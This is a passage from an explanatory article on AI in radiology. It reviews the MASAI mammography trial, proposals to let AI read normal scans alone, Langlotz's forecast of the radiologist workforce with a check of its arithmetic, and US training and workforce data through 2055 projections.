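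| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20 percent. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was no worse by this measure, but it didn't prove that AI prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity rose by a statistically significant amount, and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent.

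Finding more cancers can do harm if some would never have caused trouble. The trial didn't measure such overdiagnosis, or deaths from breast cancer. Somewhat reassuringly, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and are the more common source of overdiagnosis.

MASAI supports half of Langlotz's claim, since radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it. It can't show whether radiologists with AI did better than AI would have done alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The workload result also doesn't apply directly to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and there is no second reading to eliminate.

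### When AI does better alone

The clearest result against the other half of the claim comes from outside radiology. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76 percent and those without scored 74 percent, a difference well within chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The model dates from 2023 and the trial involved no images, so the result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI, but it still shows that doctors can have access to a better answer and fail to use it.

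The risk that a radiologist will overrule a correct reading grows as AI improves. If software is right about 70 scans out of 100, the radiologist has 30 errors to fix and 70 correct readings that they might wrongly change. If it is right about 95, only 5 errors are left to fix, and the number of correct readings at risk rises to 95. Adding the radiologist helps only if they fix more errors than they introduce.

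In a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argued that AI and radiologists should have separate roles. Radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves", Rajpurkar explained in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). AI might prepare the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, or write the report after the radiologist has reached a conclusion. Hospitals could also divide up the scans, giving some entirely to AI and others entirely to radiologists.

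Rajpurkar and Topol don't think complete automation is best either, and they want pilot programmes to test each arrangement. *Reducing Mammography Workload by Nearly 40 Percent?* (Hall, 2025) describes a study that suggests how the scans might be divided. Radiologists' involvement depended on how certain the software was about each mammogram, and the method could cut their workload by nearly 40 percent without affecting the number of cancers found.

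### Mitchell Katz's proposal

In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, the chief executive of New York City's public hospital system, proposed having AI read scans first, with radiologists stepping in only when something looked abnormal. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he said, if hospitals were ready to take on the regulators. He expected "major savings", especially in breast screening, where volumes are high and most results are normal.

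David Lubarsky, who runs a hospital network north of the city, supported him. Tech Newsday's *NYC hospital chief says AI could take over some radiology work* (2026) quotes him as saying that in low-risk patients a negative result from AI is wrong only about three times in 10,000. That rate is low partly because most women who attend screening don't have cancer. In MASAI's standard group, screening found 5 cancers per 1,000 women and nearly 2 more appeared later, so declaring every woman healthy would have been wrong only about 70 times in 10,000. The AI's rate is still far better than that, but the share of all cancers it missed would be a more useful figure.

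Radiologists objected mainly on safety grounds. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, warned of serious harm to patients if nobody checked the software. Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School returned to the comparison with flying, saying that planes have been able to fly almost autonomously for decades but that he would still choose one with two pilots (Hall (2026), in *Radiologists Respond to CEO Claim of AI Replacing Radiologists*). His preference is understandable, but a second pilot adds little to each passenger's fare, whereas a radiologist who reads thousands of normal mammograms has less time for patients with abnormal scans. Both sides also have money at stake, since hospitals pay radiologists' salaries.

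### The scans that Langlotz now expects AI to read alone

Langlotz has moved partway towards Katz's position. His December 2025 forecast, *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, includes study delegation, which means using AI to identify scans that are almost certainly normal and removing them from the radiologist's queue. He wrote that AI could do this for up to 50 percent of screening mammograms and up to 40 percent of outpatient X-rays. If radiologists read the rest, he wrote, accuracy could match or exceed that of a system with no AI.

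Langlotz cited four studies published between 2022 and 2024. Both mammography studies were retrospective: researchers ran the software on old images and worked out what would have happened. One of the two chest X-ray studies was a simulation. CAD had also looked promising in studies of this kind, and Langlotz acknowledged that more evidence was needed.

A more recent retrospective study, from Norway, supports the same conclusion. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, a commentary by Chae and Michael Yao (2026), describes the study's test of AI on 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. If radiologists had read only the mammograms that the AI rated as high-risk, human reading would have fallen by about 70 percent, and screening would have missed 2.7 percent of the cancers it had originally found.

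Langlotz used these results generously in his forecast. His central estimates were 50 and 40 percent, the most that the studies supported. He also applied the 40 percent to X-rays in general, although hospital inpatients are sicker than outpatients and fewer of their scans will be normal. Normal scans are probably quicker to read, so removing 40 percent of the scans should save less than 40 percent of the time. He described his results as the upper end of a range and expected "significant resistance" to delegation.

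Letting AI clear some scans alone doesn't fit the autopilot analogy, because a pilot is on board every flight and can take over, while no radiologist would look at the scans that AI had cleared. It is more like an airline flying only its easiest routes without a pilot. Langlotz would still have radiologists read nearly everything else. For CT, MRI and other types of scan, he assumed that AI could clear only 3 percent alone, and he called even that speculative.

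Hospitals would then need another way to catch the software's mistakes. Radiologists could reread a sample of the cleared scans, but if AI is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, as Lubarsky says, they would have to reread roughly 3,300 scans to find each error. Hospitals could instead count the cancers that appear later, as the Swedish researchers did, but that can take two years or more.

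## The radiology workforce since 2016 and Langlotz's forecast

Few people took Hinton's advice. American programmes have offered more radiology training posts in most years since 2016, and the country has more radiologists than it had then. Patients also wait longer for their results. In December 2025 Langlotz predicted that AI could cut the hours radiologists need for a given number of scans by a third within five years. He still thought job losses unlikely, because he expected growth in the number of scans to more than offset the hours saved.

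### Training posts and practising radiologists

AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports four data series that Ajay Malhotra and colleagues at Yale drew from national datasets. Residency positions are posts that programmes offer in the annual match, which pairs medical graduates with the hospitals that will train them.

| What the series counts | Years | Start | End | Change |
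|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residency positions offered | 2010–2025 | 1,090 | 1,449 | +33% |
| Residents in training | 2010–2024 | 4,584 | 5,630 | +23% |
| Practising radiologists | 2010–2022 | 34,328 | 38,306 | +12% |
| Practising radiologists per 100,000 people | 2010–2022 | 11.1 | 11.5 | +4% |

Much of the gap between 33 and 12 percent arises because the two figures cover different periods. Match results in AuntMinnie (2026) put the 2022 total at 1,324 positions by the same count, so positions rose 21 percent while the number of practising radiologists rose 12 percent. A new position also takes at least five years to produce a radiologist, and other radiologists retire in the meantime. Between 2002 and 2025, radiology positions grew 66 percent, compared with 89 percent for all specialties, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*.

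The count of practising radiologists is poor evidence about AI because it stops in 2022. A doctor who finished residency that year would normally have applied in the autumn of 2016, so almost everyone in the count had chosen the specialty by the time Hinton spoke.

Training positions are more informative because programmes can change them every year. About two thirds of the growth since 2010 had happened by 2022, but the pace then doubled, from about 20 positions a year to about 42. In 2026 programmes added 64 more. (Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) gives a lower total for that year, 1,478, because it leaves out positions reserved for doctors who already have some training.) Many radiology departments expanded even though they were using AI by then, but they were responding to an existing shortage, and a resident who starts in 2026 will not finish until 2031.

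Works in Progress reports that American radiologists earned an average of $520,000 in 2025, 48 percent more than in 2015. Part of the increase is inflation, but radiology would probably not have become the second-best-paid specialty if employers expected to need far fewer radiologists soon.

### Whether the forecasts put students off

A resident quoted earlier knew people who had avoided radiology because of predictions like Hinton's. If many students did the same, some training positions should have gone unfilled. APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, counted 10 unfilled diagnostic positions in 2018, 35 in 2020, none in 2023 and 20 in 2025. The 2026 match left 30 unfilled. From 2018 to 2026, programmes failed to fill about 135 of some 10,500 positions, or 1.3 percent. The forecasts therefore can't have reduced the number of new radiologists by much, though they may have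 changed who applied.

Radiology became less popular with applicants between 2018 and 2020, when the number of positions per 100 applicants rose from 55 to 64. Students who applied in those years had been choosing a specialty just after Hinton's remark, so he may have put some of them off. Applications then recovered, and by 2023 there were only 50 positions per 100 applicants, even though AI had improved a great deal.

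The number of applicants has fallen 15.5 percent from its 2023 peak. Over the same three years, the number applying to all specialties fell only about 2 percent, so something about radiology in particular seems to have put people off. AI chatbots are an obvious possible cause. Another is a change in the application system, which now asks students to signal which programmes they prefer and may discourage them from applying to radiology as a fallback. APDR's counts aren't enough to separate these explanations.

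### Longer waits and the causes of the shortage

Researchers at the Neiman Health Policy Institute, the research arm of the American College of Radiology, measured how long Medicare patients' scans waited to be read. The average rose from about 2.2 hours in 2014 to 4.6 hours in 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Imaging delays surge as radiology workforce hits limits*. An update covering office and outpatient scans, described by Imaging Technology News (2026), found a further 27 percent rise in 2024, which brings the average to roughly six hours. CT scans waited almost five times as long as in 2014.

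Nearly all of the increase came after 2021. AI was spreading through radiology departments in those years, so whatever time it saved was too little to stop waits from growing.

The college blames rising demand and the number of radiologists who leave. According to ACR, the share leaving each year rose from 1.1 percent in 2014 to 2.5 percent in 2022, and had already reached 2.0 percent before the pandemic. In a workforce of about 37,500, the increase from 2014 to 2022 amounts to about 525 more departures a year, equal to more than a third of the posts in a year's match. Small practices have also been merging into larger ones, where more radiologists specialise in one part of the body, and these subspecialists are 37 percent more likely to leave the workforce.

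Andrew Rosenkrantz and Ryan Cummings of NYU Langone Health doubt that departures are the main cause of the radiologist shortage. In Medicare billing data for 2019 to 2024, they found that radiologists left at a lower rate than other health care providers (AuntMinnie's *Attrition isn’t to blame for radiologist shortage in U.S*). The two findings are compatible, because radiologists' rate can double and still be lower than other providers'. Radiology's shortage is also not unusual, since federal forecasters expect the country to have 90 percent of the radiologists it needs in 2038 and 88 percent of the doctors it needs overall.

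Britain has fewer radiologists for its population than most comparable countries. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows* gives 10.3 radiologists, including trainees, per 100,000 people, against an average of 12.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. British radiology departments are still short of radiologists, although most departments use AI.

### The dispute over falling imaging use

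In April 2026 the Harvard economist David Cutler and a doctoral student, Lev Klarnet, argued instead in *JAMA Health Forum* that lower imaging use had "helped to minimize a potential shortage of radiologists", allowing the country to manage without more of them. Their evidence included a 2019 study that found imaging use had levelled off or declined between 2010 and 2016, according to Radiology Business' *Harvard economist claims imaging volumes are falling, blunting need for more radiologists*.

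The Neiman institute replied in October, pointing out that the study's data end in 2016 and that Medicare changed how it counted some scans during the period. Vijay Rao, a co-author of the 2019 study, joined the reply and said its findings shouldn't be taken as evidence about demand today (Neiman Health Policy Institute's *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (2026)). The institute's parent body has an interest in the argument because it has asked Congress to fund more radiology training posts, but the objection about dates is correct.

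Part of the disagreement is about what to count. At one large Boston hospital, the number of scans per inpatient admission, adjusted for how sick the patients were, fell from 1.68 in 2012 to 1.35 in 2023. Meanwhile, radiologists' work on CT rose 81 percent and on MRI 91 percent, in units that weight complex scans more heavily (AuntMinnie's *Is more reliance on advanced imaging leading to higher workloads?*). Doctors there were replacing X-rays and ultrasound with scans that take longer to read. Similarly, CT scans in emergency departments nationally rose from 18.7 to 36.5 per 100 Medicare patients between 2013 and 2023, while imaging as a whole stayed flat, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CT utilization nearly doubles in 10 years*.

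Cutler and Klarnet may be right about the early 2010s. Waiting times for scans to be read barely changed until 2021, which suggests that radiologists had been keeping up. But their account is wrong for 2026, because radiologists' work has grown even where the number of scans has not. The number of radiologists has also risen, though only slightly faster than the population.

Radiology Business cited a 31 percent rise in caseloads since 2018 as evidence against Cutler. But its article *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* attributes that rise to the busiest quarter of radiologists, who were also working nearly 20 percent more shifts.

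### How Langlotz built his forecast

Langlotz posted his single-author paper *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* on the preprint server medRxiv on 22 December 2025. It is a task-based analysis, which splits a job into tasks and estimates a technology's effect on each to estimate its effect on the whole job.

He took his figures for how radiologists spend their working day from two observational studies, one of 14 radiologists at three Canadian hospitals and the other focused on a single neuroradiology trainee. He then divided reading time among types of scan, using the number of each performed in the United States, the share that radiologists read and a standard measure of how much work each involves. Next, he listed 15 uses of AI, such as drafting reports or summarising a patient's history, and estimated how much each would change the time spent on each task over five years.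 He gave central, low and high estimates, based on published evidence where it existed and otherwise on his own judgement.

Langlotz assumed that the effects were independent, so he multiplied them. For CT, he assumed AI would prevent 3 percent of orders and clear 3 percent of scans without a radiologist. On the remaining scans, report drafting would save 20 percent of the reading time, history summaries 2 percent, and sorting the queue and suggesting diagnoses 1 percent each. Software that looks for conditions nobody asked about would add 2 percent, since a radiologist has to check and report what it finds. The result is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 1.02, or about 0.74, a saving of 26 percent.

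The same calculation gives savings of 55 percent for X-rays and 62 percent for mammograms. These are so large because of study delegation, in which AI clears some scans alone. Without it, both savings would drop to about a quarter. Across all tasks, Langlotz estimated a 33 percent cut in hours, with a range of 14 to 49 percent.

Report drafting matters most for CT, and the evidence for it is limited. Langlotz cited one measured gain, a 15 percent rise in productivity on X-rays, and assumed 20 percent for every type of scan because he expected drafting to help more with complex ones. He also treated a 20 percent rise in productivity as a 20 percent cut in time. A radiologist who reads 120 scans in the time 100 used to take spends only 17 percent less time on each. Correcting this would lower his total from 33 to about 31 percent, a small change compared with his range.

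Langlotz acknowledged that many of his assumptions came from his own experience. He found no published evidence on how history summaries, diagnostic suggestions or tools for communicating urgent results affect radiologists' productivity. He grouped image-guided procedures with reading, although AI may not speed them up much, and he left out the new work of monitoring AI. He also expected hospitals to adopt the tools in phases, with some never adopting all of them.

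An earlier study, *Workload of diagnostic radiologists in the foreseeable future* (2021), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It examined recent imaging research and judged that more than 86 percent of the AI studies would add to radiologists' work, mostly through extra processing and reading time. Langlotz's estimates are partly consistent with this, since he expected large savings only from drafting and delegation, and almost none from software that detects abnormalities or reorders the queue.

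### Whether more scans will make up for the savings

Langlotz wrote that growth in imaging would probably "more than offset" the cut in hours, but he didn't include that growth in his model. If each scan takes 0.67 of the hours it takes now, the number of scans has to rise 49 percent in five years (1/0.67 = 1.49), or 8.3 percent a year, to keep total hours level.

Langlotz bases his case for growth on the number of CT and MRI scans, which nearly doubled over the past decade. Even a full doubling in ten years means growth of about 41 percent in five, which falls short. At 4 percent a year, the number of scans would rise only 22 percent in five years.

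| Cut in hours per scan | Growth in scans needed over five years | Total hours if scans grow 4% a year | Total hours if scans double in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (low estimate) | 16% (3.1% a year) | up 5% | up 22% |
| 33% (central estimate) | 49% (8.3% a year) | down 18% | down 5% |
| 49% (high estimate) | 96% (14.4% a year) | down 38% | down 28% |

Langlotz's conclusion therefore follows from his low estimate but not from his central one, even with the growth he cites. He regards his results as the upper end of what is likely, so he may expect a smaller cut. If scans double in ten years, total hours rise as long as AI saves less than 29 percent.

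The near doubling comes from the Boston hospital study, which covers only inpatients at one 866-bed academic centre (Radiology Business, *Radiologists’ inpatient workload increases significantly despite dip in disease severity*). CT and MRI work there grew by about 6 percent a year, while the total number of scans grew by only 17 percent in eleven years. Growth in CT and MRI can't stand in for growth in all imaging, because AI saves the most time on X-rays and mammograms. If CT scans doubled in a decade, total CT hours would rise slightly. The number of X-rays would have to more than double in five years to keep X-ray hours level, but doctors at the Boston hospital were ordering fewer of them per adjusted admission.

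The existing shortage helps Langlotz's case. A continuing shortage of staff matters much more than the backlog of unread scans, since an average wait of six hours amounts to less than a day's work, which radiologists would need to clear only once. If today's radiologists can supply only 90 percent of the hours that hospitals want, scans would have to rise only 34 percent, or 6.1 percent a year, to keep all the radiologists busy. Growth fast enough to double the number of scans in ten years would be sufficient, but growth of 4 percent a year would leave about 9 percent of radiologists' hours unneeded.

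Langlotz also assumed that the number of radiologists would stay "relatively static". The American College of Radiology counted 17.3 percent more radiologists in 2023 than in 2014. If the workforce kept growing at that rate, about 1.8 percent a year, scans would have to rise by around 63 percent in five years to keep radiologists as busy as they are now, ignoring the shortage.

Slower adoption would change the result more than any of this. If AI took ten years to deliver the 33 percent cut, scans would need to grow only 4.1 percent a year to offset it. Langlotz compares AI to the digital systems that replaced film, which made radiologists more productive without displacing them. Works in Progress reports that radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital read 98 percent more CT scans for the same work within a year of the switch, and that none lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging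 per insured American rose 60 percent, partly because faster results made doctors more willing to order scans. This is a good precedent for elastic demand, but the rise averaged about 6 percent a year, less than the growth needed over five years under Langlotz's central estimate.

A fall in total hours would not necessarily put radiologists out of work. At recent rates, about 12 percent of them will leave over five years anyway, and many of the rest might welcome shorter days. But if hospitals reduced staff by not replacing people who leave, the new radiologists Hinton's advice was about would struggle to find jobs.

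### Projections to 2055

Langlotz cites a Neiman study for the number of radiologists. AuntMinnie's *HPI* describes that study and a companion study of demand. The researchers started from the 37,482 radiologists enrolled with Medicare in 2023. They projected 47,119 in 2055 (up 25.7 percent) if the number of training positions stays fixed, and 52,591 (up 40.3 percent) if it keeps growing.

They projected that demand would rise by 17 to 27 percent over the same 32 years, depending on the type of scan, mostly because of population growth. This assumes that people of a given age, sex and insurance status keep having as many scans as they do now. If recent trends in use continue until 2030, the projections range from a 5.6 percent fall to a 45.2 percent rise. Even the highest figure is below the 49 percent that Langlotz's central estimate requires in five years.

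The projections are cautious by design, since much of the past growth in CT and MRI came from doctors ordering more scans per patient. They are also based on the number of scans, so they leave out some of the extra work that complex scans involve. But if they are roughly right, AI would not have to save much time to end the shortage.

Radiologists doubted the projections, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055*. Ned Holman, who practises in Alaska, said nobody knows what technologies or laws will change the supply of readings, and urged caution about adding training posts. Ben White, the neuroradiologist who objected to Amodei's remarks, called thirty-year forecasts "a fool's errand". He said that other clinicians already read a growing share of scans and that a shortage lasting thirty years would be remarkable. Eric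 Christensen, the lead author, agreed that the criticisms were fair and that AI's effect was unknown. He defended the studies as a way to compare more predictable influences. For example, a return to pre-pandemic departure rates would add 3,116 radiologists by 2055.
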